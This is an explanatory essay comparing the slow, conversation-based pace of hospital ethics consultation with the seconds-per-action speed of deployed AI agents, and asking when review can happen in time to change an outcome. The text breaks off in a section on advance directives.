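# Can ethical review work at the speed of deployed autonomous systems?

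## What ethical review is, and how fast autonomous systems act

Ethical review is any step at which a person, a committee or a program judges whether an action is right, separately from whoever proposes it. Hospitals have practised one form of it for decades. When doctors, patients and relatives disagree about treatment, an ethics team may spend hours or days on one case, reading the patient's record and talking with the people concerned before giving advice. AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, work much faster. A coding agent can take several actions a minute, and one instruction from its user sometimes sets off more than a hundred. Advice that arrives after an action has taken effect cannot change it, so the practical question is whether a reviewer can judge an agent's actions in time to stop them.

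### Ethics consultation in hospitals

An ethics consultation is advice from a person, a small team or a committee on the ethical question in one patient's case. This is close to the definition in *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on what consultation achieves.

The draft 3rd edition of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, by the consultants' professional society, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), describes a terminally ill patient who can still decide for herself and wants her life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. Her family presses her to continue, and she agrees to wait for a time against her own wishes. ASBH sees at least two acceptable courses. The decision belongs to the patient, and consultants may talk with the family about respecting her values but should take care not to push her.

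Ethics consultants identify the ethical question, read the medical record and any relevant policies, bring the parties together, set out the acceptable options with reasons, and make a recommendation where one is appropriate. Much of this is conversation, which presumably accounts for much of the time it takes. ASBH describes consultation as happening in "real-time" only in the sense that the patient's care is still under way. One of its sample recommendations is to hold another family meeting in a week.

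The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultations*, part of the US medical profession's code of ethics, limits consultants to giving advice. Patients and physicians may decline the advice, but physicians who do so should explain why.

Ethics committees grew out of disputes that new medical technology created. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, starts in Seattle in 1962, where the physician Belding Scribner had made long-term dialysis possible but had only 17 outpatient places. Scribner appointed a committee, mostly of lay people, to choose among the candidates. The members weighed factors including age, occupation, marital status and income, and critics soon named them the "God Committee". In 1975 a New Jersey hospital refused to take Karen Quinlan, a 21-year-old in a vegetative state, off her respirator when her parents asked. The state's Supreme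 Court sided with the parents the next year and suggested that ethics committees might advise in such cases as an alternative to the courts. More disputes followed over severely impaired newborns and feeding tubes, and in 1992 the body that accredits US hospitals began to require some mechanism for dealing with ethical issues. By Aulisio's figures, about 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in the early 1980s and more than 90% had one by the late 1990s.

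Hospitals must still have a process that lets staff, patients and families address ethical issues. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, kept this requirement in its *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. According to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of how hospitals employ ethicists, hospitals don't have to run a consultation service to meet the requirement, although larger ones usually do.

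Aulisio lists time pressure among the needs that led to ethics committees, but in the Karen Quinlan case, her parents, her doctors and the courts had months to decide.

### Autonomous systems and AI agents

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task by choosing its own next steps, without a person directing each one. Driverless taxis and AI agents are examples. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt add in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents pursue complex goals over time with limited human oversight.

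Most current agents run as a loop around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model receives a task and issues a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such as open a file or query a database. Each call is roughly one action. The result goes back to the model, which issues the next call, and so on until the task is finished or something interrupts the loop.

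*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system; its tools do not determine it. The same agent with the same tools can wait for approval at every step in one office and run unattended in another, so the time available for review depends partly on how people configure the agent.

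The best public figures on how fast agents act come from coding. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops for any reason. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic found that each user instruction leads to around 10 actions on average.

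Dividing the average number of actions by the median duration gives about 13 actions a minute, or one every four or five seconds. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because a few very long stretches pull the average duration above the median. Even at half that rate, a reviewer checking every action would have only about nine seconds for each.

Other data fit this general picture and show that the number of tool calls varies widely between requests. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington analysis of real coding-agent use, a request leads to 8.9 tool calls on average, but the median request leads to one, and the busiest 1% lead to 95 or more. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of 13 million sessions from June 2026 of GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. They found 761 million calls to a language model, or nearly 60 per session, and almost every call came with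 a tool execution. A human reviewer could keep up with most requests but would struggle with the long chains of calls.

Coding may also be an extreme case. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey with 20 case studies of deployed agents. In 16 of the case studies, the agents followed workflows that people had laid out in advance. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than 10 steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. These findings weaken the view that agents act quickly and without supervision, but less than they might seem to, because ten steps can take a coding agent under a minute.

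### Review before, during and after an action

Reviewers can assess a system before it is deployed, while it is acting, or afterwards. Before deployment, a company board or a regulator can spend months on a system, but has to judge it by its intended uses because there is no actual case yet. Afterwards, investigators have the actual case and its results, and can reverse some effects and change the rules for next time. Only review during the action can use the facts of a case to change what happens in that case, and speed matters most at this stage. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which need not involve approving each step.

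Gardhouse and colleagues show why review before deployment is not enough for agents. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on assessing products before they reach the market, which works best if their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. As a counterexample, they cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. The instructions were modest, and the results looked fine at first. But the agent went on to repeatedly sell metal cubes below cost, give steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and propose to deliver products in person wearing a blazer and tie. The stakes were trivial, but the problems built up over many transactions, and anyone reviewing the plan beforehand would probably have missed them.

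### Ethical questions and safety questions

An ethical question concerns whose interests count, what people consented to, or which harm is acceptable. A safety or permission question is narrower and concerns whether a command is dangerous and whether someone with authority approved it.

A command can pass a safety check and still raise an ethical question. Anthropic's data on agents include a group of tool calls that retrieve patients' medical records. Suppose a hospital administrator has an agent collect the names of everyone treated for depression in the past year, so that the hospital can ask them for donations. A check for dangerous or unauthorised commands would allow this, because the command only reads data and the administrator's account has access to the records. But the patients disclosed their condition to get treatment, and inspecting the command cannot show whether they would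 accept this use of the information. Conversely, a good safety check should catch a command that wipes a programmer's own test database, even though it raises hardly any ethical question.

Permission checks and ethical review overlap considerably. Deleting a stranger's files is both unauthorised and a wrong to the stranger, so a permission check will prevent some unethical acts without anyone having thought about ethics. A count of blocked commands is therefore weak evidence about ethical judgement unless one also knows what the reviewer was looking for.

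### Four questions about any review

The same four questions apply to a hospital committee, a company's review board and a program that screens an agent's commands.

- Who or what triggers the review? The trigger is the person, rule or signal that starts it. If nobody notices an ethical problem, even an excellent reviewer is of no use.
- How long does it take? Review time runs from the trigger to usable advice.
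- How often do people, or systems, follow the advice? Uptake is the share of cases in which the advice given is carried out.
- What does the review change? High uptake can mean that the advice was persuasive, or that it recommended what everyone was going to do anyway.

Review time means little without something to compare it with. The review window is the time from when someone or something proposes an action to when nobody can stop or undo it any more. The basic condition for useful review is that review time must be shorter than the review window. Strictly, this is necessary but not sufficient, because the trigger may come late. If the trigger comes a delay *d* after the proposal, review takes a time *r*, and the window lasts *w*, then the advice arrives in time only if

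*d* + *r* < *w*

and even then somebody needs a moment to act on it. A one-hour consultation fails within a two-hour window if nobody asks for it until the second hour is well under way.

The time available for ethical review depends on what happens by default while people deliberate. Karen Quinlan's respirator kept running while her parents and the hospital argued about it, so they had time to deliberate. A cardiac arrest leaves only minutes. The American Medical Association also distinguishes ordinary cases, in which everyone involved should have timely access to ethics consultation, from urgent ones, in which they should have access "as feasible". An AI agent usually goes ahead with its next action during deliberation unless someone has built in a pause.

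That default is less alarming if people can undo the action later. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that most review windows are far longer than the few seconds between one action and the next. But Claude judged each call in isolation, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions. Some effects also outlast a reversal. For example, an administrator can withdraw access to a medical record, but people who have already read it may still remember what it says.

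Timely review can still fail if the reviewer adds nothing. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite evidence that it is wrong. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even with systems that perform a single automated task. A 1997 report behind the American Medical Association's guidance relayed a similar warning about people, that ethics "experts" might receive more deference than they deserve.

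Review is symbolic if removing it would not change what the system does. This removal test is harder to run than to state, because it requires comparing cases with the review to similar cases without it. Counting refusals can't replace that comparison, because a committee that never rejects a proposal may still lead people to drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Rejections also have no effect if people carry out the proposals anyway.

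The removal test also doesn't measure every benefit of review. A written consultation lets others see later who decided what and why. Families and staff may be reassured that someone heard them, even when the decision stays the same. According to the 1997 report, consultation is also valuable partly as a "reflective space" in which staff feel comfortable raising ethical issues. Researchers have often measured such benefits. Of the 48 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 31 reported on the quality of the service, including people's satisfaction with it, while 19 reported on clinical factors.

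## Who asks for an ethics consultation in a hospital

Most US hospitals have an ethics consultation service, but most services handle only a few cases a year. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) sampled 600 general hospitals at random and sought answers from the person most involved in ethics work at each. Based on the 462 hospitals that took part in 2017 and 2018, it estimates that 86.3% of US general hospitals have a service. The median service had handled three cases in the previous year, and 14% had handled none. The mean was 17.1 because a few services were very busy, including one that reported 750 cases. The national total is about 68,000 case consultations a year.

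A similar survey in 1999 and 2000 put the national total at about 35,000 consultations. Almost all the growth since then came from hospitals with at least 400 beds, which make up only a tenth of hospitals. The table gives Fox and colleagues' figures by hospital size. The medians cover only hospitals that have a consultation service.

| Hospital beds | Hospitals with a service | Median cases a year, 2000 | Median cases a year, 2018 |
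|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 76.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100–199 | 96.1% | 3 | 4 |
| 200–299 | 97.6% | 6 | 6 |
| 300–399 | 95.6% | 10 | 14 |
| 400–499 | 97.7% | 12 | 26.5 |
| 500 or more | 97.9% | 15 | 32 |

Half of US general hospitals are in the smallest size category, and only about 55% of those had held any ethics consultations in the past year.

Few hospital admissions involve an ethics consultation. *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (Homan and Gremmels, 2024) reports data that a group of ethicists collected from 330 hospitals for 2021. These hospitals held 9,759 consultations among 2.78 million admissions, or about 3.5 per 1,000. The true national rate is probably lower, because the group recruited hospitals through ethics mailing lists, and those that volunteered are likely to be more active in ethics consultation than most.

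The consultation rate seems to have changed little between 2021 and 2023. *How Does Your Ethics Program Compare?* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports 15,725 consultations at 465 hospitals in 2023, or 14.7 per 100 beds, compared with 14.2 in 2021. Each hospital used its own definition of a consultation, and some counted informal phone calls.

### Staffing and the number of requests

Larger hospitals hold more ethics consultations, and having more patients doesn't fully explain this, because the number per bed also rises steeply with size. Fox and Duke (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals: Determinants of Consultation Volume*, used the national survey to model how many cases a service handles. Size, links to a medical school and an urban location were all associated with more cases through staffing. The staffing measures that mattered were the share of cases that one consultant handled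 alone, whether the survey respondent's main role included the word "ethics", and especially the number of full-time ethics staff.

Fox and Duke conclude that ethics consultation is "supply-sensitive" care, meaning that the amount people receive depends on the capacity to provide it as well as on their need. An ethicist who is on the wards every day gets asked questions that nobody would take to a committee of volunteers.

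A regression can't show which way the effect runs, since a hospital with many cases also has good reason to hire an ethicist. But the records of individual hospitals suggest that supply matters. According to Relias Media's *Data Tell the Story of Ethics' Increasing Workload*, staff at North York hospital requested 131 consultations in 2017, when it had a full-time ethicist. Requests fell for two years after the post became half-time, but later recovered to 102. At Houston Methodist, consultations rose from 120 in 2011 to 450 in 2013 after ethicists ran a campaign to tell staff about the service. The number of ethical problems there is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in two years.

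The benchmarking data fit this account less well. Between 2021 and 2023, ethics staff per bed in the participating hospitals grew by nearly a fifth, but consultations per bed grew by only about 4%. The two rounds covered different sets of hospitals, so this is weak evidence against the idea that more ethics staff lead to more consultations. Still, publicity may matter as much as staff numbers.

The number of consultations is a poor measure of how many ethical problems a hospital has. A low count may mean that there are few problems, that staff handle them well by themselves, or that nobody knows whom to call.

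### Who may ask and who does

Fox and colleagues' respondents at every hospital with an active service said that anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. Only 2.4% of services needed permission from the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, down from 9% in 2000. Hardly any needed permission from the patient or their representative. But 55% had to notify the attending physician first, which could discourage a nurse whose complaint is about that physician, while 25% had to notify the patient or representative.

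In practice, staff make most of the requests. The same national survey also found that patients and families never request a consultation in 56% of hospitals. The pattern is similar in children's medicine, where parents are usually present and closely involved. *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care* (the neonatal survey) asked 103 people to name who had started their last five consultations. They named physicians 141 times, nurses 114 times and parents twice. In *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making*, which covers 18 years of cases at a children's hospital, physicians made more than three quarters of the requests.

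Many patients cannot ask for an ethics consultation themselves. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* (Mahadevan, Azizi and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 236 patients at a Californian teaching hospital between 2017 and 2021. About 84% lacked the capacity to make decisions, for example because they were unconscious or on a breathing tube, and the treating team started the consultations.

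Relying on staff to ask can also make some patients wait longer. English-speaking patients had their first consultation a median of seven days after admission, compared with 20 days for Spanish-speaking patients. The difference remained after controlling for age, but it rests on only 30 Spanish-speaking patients. Mahadevan and colleagues suspect that language barriers are partly responsible. If so, some of these patients spent almost two extra weeks in hospital before an ethics review, however quickly the ethics team worked once contacted.

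### Why doctors and nurses ask, and why they don't

Doctors usually request an ethics consultation for help with people rather than with moral reasoning. In late 1999 and early 2000, interviewers telephoned 344 US doctors in internal medicine, cancer care and critical care, and 190 said they had requested one. In 57% of the usable answers, the trigger for the latest request was a conflict, a difficult patient or family, or the doctor's own distress, such as frustration at prolonging a painful death. Only about 4% of doctors wanted help thinking through the ethical issues, and about 1% asked because they anticipated a problem. These interviews are old, but conflict still seems to be the main trigger, since 59% of case consultations in the national survey of 2017 and 2018 involved it.

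The best evidence on what deters people from requesting an ethics consultation comes from one academic medical centre, the University of California San Diego. Its ethics consultants are on call day and night, and anyone involved in a patient's care can page them. They handle about 115 cases a year for 808 beds, almost exactly the average rate in the 2021 benchmarking data. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to about 3,800 doctors, nurses and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Of those who replied, 92% of doctors and 85% of nurses had faced an ethical dilemma at work, but only 51% of doctors and 35% of nurses had ever requested a consultation.

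Of the doctors who had never asked for a consultation, 41% said they had never felt the need for help, which was their most common reason. A third didn't know the service existed, and 31% of the nurses didn't know how to contact it. Fewer than 10% of any group worried that a consultation would slow decisions down or complicate matters.

Hierarchy mattered mainly to lower-ranking staff. About 17% of the nurses and advance practice providers who had never requested a consultation thought that the attending physician would not agree to one, compared with 3% of doctors. One nurse wrote that ethics was "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons", and another had not known that nurses could request a consultation. The formal rules already allowed them to ask, so changing those rules again would not have helped much.

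Poor earlier experience also put people off. Staff who didn't want to use the service again complained that some consultants were much better than others, that the advice was too general, or that it was plainly wrong. One respondent would exhaust every other option first. Cederquist and colleagues collected these complaints as free comments, so they couldn't tell how common each one was. The survey results as a whole need some caution because only about 10% of doctors and 5.5% of nurses replied. Staff interested in ethics were probably more likely to answer, so awareness across the hospital may be even lower.

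Some of the same obstacles exist outside large hospitals. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 35% of respondents from palliative care teams and 24% from hospices named lack of awareness of ethics services as a barrier. A third of the respondents from palliative care teams also said that colleagues made little use of consultation even when they recognised a need for it. The most common barrier in both settings was finding a time when everyone could meet.

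### Rules that require a consultation

A hospital can rely less on people speaking up by requiring a consultation in certain situations. *Policies for Mandatory Ethics Consultations at U.S. Academic Teaching Hospitals* (Neal, Pearlman and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 of the 50 hospitals approached, each the main teaching hospital of a top-ranked US medical school. Eighteen had at least one mandatory policy, and 17 of these described 20 triggers in total. Nine triggers concerned families who request treatment that may be inappropriate, such as intensive care with almost no prospect of benefit. Seven concerned unrepresented patients, who can't make decisions and have nobody to make them for them. Most of the rest were unusual situations, such as collecting sperm from a man who has died.

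Such a policy makes the trigger a fact about the case instead of a person's decision to ask, but often only partly. A rule about inappropriate treatment applies only once someone judges that the treatment might be inappropriate, so a doctor who never considers the question won't trigger it. Staff also need to know the rule. Only 12 of the 18 hospitals had put their policies in writing, and a critical care researcher quoted in *Policy on Inappropriate Treatment* warns that having a policy is very different from having one that clinicians know and use.

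A rule requiring ethics consultation is easier to apply when a visible act triggers it. Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required a consultation before staff withdraw life-sustaining treatment from any patient. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 intensive-care patients who had such a consultation between 2013 and 2020. In the last three years of the study, the ethics team recorded a conflict between the family and the clinical team in 40% of cases involving neurological patients and 31% of the others. The rule therefore brought ethicists into many cases without such a conflict, and probably nobody would have referred some of these voluntarily. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 59% in the US survey, because the Taiwanese team counted uncertainty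 as a form of conflict and recorded disputes within families or among staff separately.

Conflicts between families and clinical teams had been more common at the start of the study, at 59% and 45%. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the policy, but they had no control group, and the number of consultations rose every year. If the added cases were simpler, the percentage with a conflict would have fallen even if consultation did nothing to prevent disputes.

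The Taiwanese rule also starts a review only when someone wants to stop treatment, so it misses patients who would have wanted to stop but whom everyone continues to treat. By the end of the study, the consultation still came an average of 12 to 14 days after admission to intensive care. That was probably the right time for some patients, but a rule tied to withdrawal can't help those who needed the question raised in the first week.

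Some clinical ethicists dislike all mandatory policies. Hospitals don't usually force doctors to consult other specialists, and staff may come to see ethicists as a kind of police. Defenders reply that without a rule, two similar patients can receive very different treatment depending on which doctor is in charge. This argument seems strong in the case of unrepresented patients, who have no relative to object.

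### Do voluntary requests miss problems that nobody disputes?

A voluntary request depends on someone noticing an ethical problem, knowing about the service and thinking that a consultation is worth the effort and the possible risk of annoying a superior. An open conflict makes the problem obvious and gives people a reason to call. When everyone agrees, they have little reason to call, even if they are wrong. A team might agree on aggressive treatment for an unconscious patient with no family without anyone asking what the patient would have wanted. If this argument is right, voluntary requests are a good way to find disputes but tend to miss errors that people share.

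The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Among the San Diego doctors who gave reasons for requesting a consultation, 45% wanted help with an unrepresented patient and 31% wanted someone to mediate a conflict. So voluntary requests do bring in some cases without a dispute, but they can't bring in cases where no staff member sees a problem.

Patients and families see many ethical problems that never reach an ethicist. Noorulhuda, Grady and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of patients' and family members' ethical concerns to their healthcare providers*, surveyed 671 patients and relatives in five hospitals around Washington and Baltimore. Seventy per cent described an ethically difficult situation in their own or a relative's care. This figure includes past illnesses as well as the current stay, so it is not directly comparable with the rate of 3.5 consultations per 1,000 admissions,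 but the gap is so large that formal consultation can be reaching only a small fraction of these situations. About a fifth of those who had faced one felt powerless to voice their opinion, and nearly a quarter agreed at least slightly that the clinician was part of the problem. This matters because clinicians make most of the requests for consultation.

The main reply is that people settle many ethical problems well without a formal consultation. In Noorulhuda and colleagues' own data, 64% of the respondents who had faced a difficult situation had discussed it with someone on the care team, and 77% of those who rated the discussion found it helpful. *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?* (Carter, Brockman and colleagues, 2018) describes nine settings in which staff at one children's hospital regularly discuss ethical issues, including a nursing ethics forum, ethics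 rounds in intensive care and palliative care conferences. Formal consultations account for a tiny share of these discussions. Carter and colleagues suspect that most hospitals have similar arrangements, although they studied only their own.

This reply convincingly explains why there are so few consultations, but it is less convincing about errors that everyone shares. Patients can find a conversation helpful without knowing whether the decision was sound, and an informal discussion also depends on someone raising the issue. Regular rounds are more promising because they happen whether or not anyone has complained.

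Trials of proactive consultation, in which ethicists get involved without waiting for a request, test part of the argument. A more direct test would be for ethicists to review a random sample of cases in which nobody requested a consultation and count how many had a serious problem that the treating team missed.

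## How long a consultation takes, and what hospitals do in emergencies

The longest delay usually comes before anyone requests an ethics consultation. After a request, advice tends to arrive within a day or two and takes a few hours of staff time. These three times have different causes, though people often conflate them when they call ethics consultation slow. For example, four hours of work can be spread over several days because a patient's daughter lives abroad.

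### The delay before anyone asks

In *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology*, Nowak, Schildmann and colleagues (2021) timed each stage of 24 requests at a hospital in Halle, Germany. Patients had been in hospital for a median of 12.5 days before the request (range 1 to 65). The first meeting then followed within a median of half a day, and the recommendation within a day of the request. The ethics team emailed a senior cardiologist every week to ask for cases, and 18 of the 24 requests came that way, but most still didn't come early in the patient's stay.

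Some of this delay is harmless. A dispute over whether to continue treatment, for example, may only start once two weeks of treatment have failed. Hospitals record when a patient was admitted but rarely when an ethical problem began, so time since admission overstates how late a request was, perhaps by a lot.

At Columbia St. Mary's, a Catholic hospital group in Milwaukee, the average time from admission to consultation fell from 26.1 days in 2003 to 7.9 days in 2007. Repenshek (2009), in *An Empirically-Driven Ethics Consultation Service*, attributes the drop to ethics becoming a more routine part of care. But the 2003 average comes from only about 17 cases, so a few very long stays could have inflated it.

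An earlier consultation isn't always better, because an early request may mean that staff lost patience with one patient sooner than with another, not that they spotted a problem promptly. Ethicists at a hospital in Springfield, Illinois, suspected that staff were quick to request consultations about limiting treatment when Black patients or their families made choices that staff disliked. Relias Media's *Study: Ethics Consults Happen Earlier If Patient Is Female* reports that the ethicists checked the records of Medicare patients from 2011 to 2014 and found that the suspicion was right only for Black women. Their consultations came an average of 5.9 days after admission, compared with 18.6 days for Black men. Across all patients, the average was 6.6 days for women and 16.1 for men.

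Evidence that delaying a consultation does harm is weak. Repenshek (2017), in *Assessing ROI for Clinical Ethics Consultation Services*, compared intensive-care patients' hospital stays with the lengths a statistical model predicted. When the consultation came one to five days after admission, patients stayed about one to three days longer than predicted. When it came after more than 15 days, they stayed 13 to 29 days longer, depending on the year. But only patients who are still in hospital after 15 days can have a consultation that late, so long stays would produce this pattern even if the timing made no difference.

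### From the request to the advice

The figures from Halle are unusual because the researchers measured them. They leave out two patients who died before the first meeting and one who left hospital against medical advice. So even though the team nearly always met within 24 hours, it was too late in one case out of eight.

Most other published figures are targets or estimates from the people who run the consultation services. Kusterbeck interviewed ethicists at Western Michigan University's medical school (WMed) and Johns Hopkins. *When Clinicians Ask Urgent Ethical Questions, Time Is of the Essence* (2020) covers Norton Healthcare, a group of five hospitals based in Louisville, Kentucky. Mahadevan and colleagues describe the service at the University of California, Irvine.

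| Service | Response after a request | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, cardiology | First meeting in half a day, recommendation in one day (medians) | Measured in 21 cases |
| UC Irvine | Ethics and care teams met within 24 hours in most cases | General description |
| Norton Healthcare | Two-person team responds within 24 hours | Target |
| Norton Healthcare | Same-day response to most requests | Staff estimate |
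| WMed | Reply within one hour | Target |
| WMed | Reply usually within three minutes | Staff estimate |
| Johns Hopkins | Reply within 15 minutes | Target |
| Johns Hopkins | Most meetings within two days | Staff estimate |

At Johns Hopkins, the ethicist on call should answer within 15 minutes, but most meetings to discuss the case happen up to two days later. The review ends with the first reply only if the ethicist can settle the question by phone.

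*Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) examined 243 consultations at a university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Of the requests with a recorded urgency, 48% needed a response within 24 hours, typically because waiting could prolong suffering or endanger the patient's life. The others could wait longer, often for days. A service that takes a day may therefore be too slow for about half of its cases.

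Ethicists disagree about how common very urgent cases are. Parker Crutchfield of WMed thinks a 24-hour standard is "not good enough", and gives the example of a patient who lacks the capacity to decide but is trying to leave the hospital. Mark Hughes of Johns Hopkins says it is rare to need a meeting within hours. Both could be right, since Crutchfield's patient needs someone competent on the phone and may not need a meeting.

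### One consultation, step by step

One of Nowak and colleagues' cases shows what takes time in a consultation. An 84-year-old woman had been resuscitated outside the hospital and had depended on a ventilator ever since. To keep her alive long term, doctors would have to place a breathing tube through her neck and a feeding tube into her stomach. Her two sons and a daughter-in-law contradicted each other about what she would want. A court-appointed guardian had the authority to decide but had never known her and didn't feel able to make the decision.

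The consultant first identifies the ethical question. According to *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, this is often the hardest part, because callers tend to ask for help deciding what to do, which isn't yet an ethical question. In this case, the question might be what the woman would have chosen and whose account of her wishes should count. The consultant also makes sure the attending physician knows about the request.

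The ethics service next reads the woman's medical record, which should show her diagnosis, her chances of recovery and any written wishes. In the national US survey by Fox and colleagues, 93% of active services often or always read the record themselves.

The consultant then talks to the doctors and nurses, the guardian, and the three relatives, perhaps separately so that each can speak freely. Services do this less consistently than they read records. 91% often or always talk one-on-one with staff, but only 70% do so with patients or relatives, and 63% directly observe the patient.

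A meeting usually follows. In Halle, the first session with the ward's doctors and nurses lasts 20 to 45 minutes, and a whole consultation takes one to four meetings. In the US, 46% of services often or always hold group meetings that include family members, compared with 67% for meetings that include staff.

Finally, the consultant makes a recommendation and writes it down. US services recommend a single best course in 46% of cases and a range of acceptable ones in 50%. The Halle team sends the doctors and nurses a draft to correct before adding it to the patient's record, which catches misunderstandings but takes some time. Ethicists at Baylor College of Medicine also check later whether anyone followed the recommendation, and count this as part of the consultation work, according to Relias Media's *Ethics Service Uses Relative Value Units to Quantify the Work of Consultants*.

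In the Springfield study, ethicists spent an average of roughly three to five hours on each consultation, ranging from 195 minutes for white women to 316 minutes for Black men. All the cases were about limiting treatment. The Baylor group also tried counting hours, but gave up because experienced consultants worked faster and so appeared to be doing less.

A consultation takes three to five hours of work spread over one or two days, which suggests that much of that time is spent waiting for people to be free. Better scheduling and an on-call rota can cut the waiting, and a good template can shorten the written note. Experience speeds up every step, but the interviews are harder to shorten. A consultant could skip the woman's sons and ask the guardian to decide from the record, which might save a day, but the decision would then leave out the people who knew her.

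The Aachen service normally begins with a meeting in which one or two ethicists help the parties reach their own agreement. If that fails, or if the parties want advice, it holds a formal consultation with three to five committee members. When time is short, an ethicist can give a recommendation at the end of the first meeting. This is a reasonable compromise because it skips the second round of deliberation but keeps the conversation with those involved.

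### Committees, teams and single consultants

The older model, in which a full committee hears each case, is slow mainly because many busy people have to find a time to meet. It is also becoming less common. Fox and colleagues found that 16% of active US services mainly used a full committee in 2018, down from 23% in 2000. Over the same period, the share that mainly relied on a single consultant rose from 9% to 19%. Small teams remained the most common, at 65%. Single consultants are most common in large hospitals, where they handle nearly half of all cases.

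Norton Healthcare deliberately switched from committee review to sending two trained people to the bedside. When Edward Dunn, its medical director of palliative care, was a surgeon elsewhere, committee members typically never spoke with the people in the dispute, and an answer could take weeks. In one case at Norton, a man with COVID-19 had spent a month on a ventilator without improving. His wife wanted to let him die, but the critical care team wanted to continue treatment. The ethicists helped them agree to withdraw it.

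After the change, requests rose, especially from nurses. Dunn thinks word of mouth about quick, useful answers promotes the service better than posters or newsletters, most of which he considers ineffective. But Norton also trained about 50 committee members and advertised the service, so the increase can't be attributed to speed alone. In Aachen, requests rose from between two and six a year to between 20 and 30 at about the time ethicists began joining regular rounds in intensive care, so familiarity is at least as likely an explanation as speed.

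Columbia St. Mary's instead sorted requests by difficulty. From 2004 to 2007, it handled 85% of them as "advisements", such as explaining a policy or joining a family meeting, and sent only 13% to a full or specially convened committee. This is probably the easiest way to save time, because most requests never go through the slow committee process. However, it depends on whoever takes the call recognising the hard ones.

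A lone consultant also has nobody to catch their mistakes or prejudices. To guard against this, at least two members of the Halle team discuss every case, even when only one or two attend the meeting. At Johns Hopkins, one person answers the page and then brings in the rest of the team. Both arrangements give the caller a fast response without leaving the judgement to one person.

### When there are only minutes

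No model of ethics consultation is fast enough for a cardiac arrest. Brain damage begins within minutes of the heart stopping. The American Heart Association estimates that, in arrests that an electric shock could reverse, the chance of survival falls by about 7% to 10% for every minute without treatment.

Hospitals decide in advance what to do if a patient's heart stops. The default is to attempt resuscitation. If a patient would not want that, or it would almost certainly fail, a doctor discusses it with the patient or the patient's representative and writes a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. The order goes in the record, and some hospitals also mark it on a wristband. When the heart stops, the nurse checks for an order, which takes seconds, and starts chest compressions if there isn't one.

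A DNR order is an advance rule, an ethical decision that someone writes down beforehand so that others can apply it without new deliberation. The conversation behind it may take an hour and may involve an ethics consultation, but it happens before the emergency. The rule works well because its condition is easy to recognise. A nurse can tell that a heart has stopped without making a moral judgement. The order covers only one response to that event, so it isn't a reason to withhold antibiotics or pain relief.

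In an advance directive, patients state their wishes about future treatment, name someone to decide for them, or both. Directives usually need interpretation, so ambulance crews in the US generally act on medical orders instead. Many states have a portable order form, often called a POLST, that turns a seriously ill patient's wishes into instructions a crew can follow at once.

When there is no do-not-resuscitate order, attempting resuscitation by default is the more reversible mistake, because doctors can withdraw treatment later if it turns out that the patient didn't want it, whereas nobody can correct a wrongful decision to let someone die. But chest compressions often break ribs, and some patients survive with severe brain damage. Resuscitating the 84-year-old in Halle left the decision about further treatment open, but her family and a stranger then had to argue about what she would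 have wanted.

### When the advance decision is missing, vague or out of date

Only roughly 20% to 30% of US adults had an advance directive, according to Repenshek's 2009 article. Columbia St. Mary's adopted a programme to help patients plan ahead, and 59% of the patients who died in its hospitals in 2006 and 2007 had a directive. The share of ethics requests that concerned working out a patient's wishes fell from 47% in 2005 to 31.5% in 2007. Repenshek had no comparison group, but the result makes sense, since staff don't need a consultation to work out wishes that a patient has already made clear.

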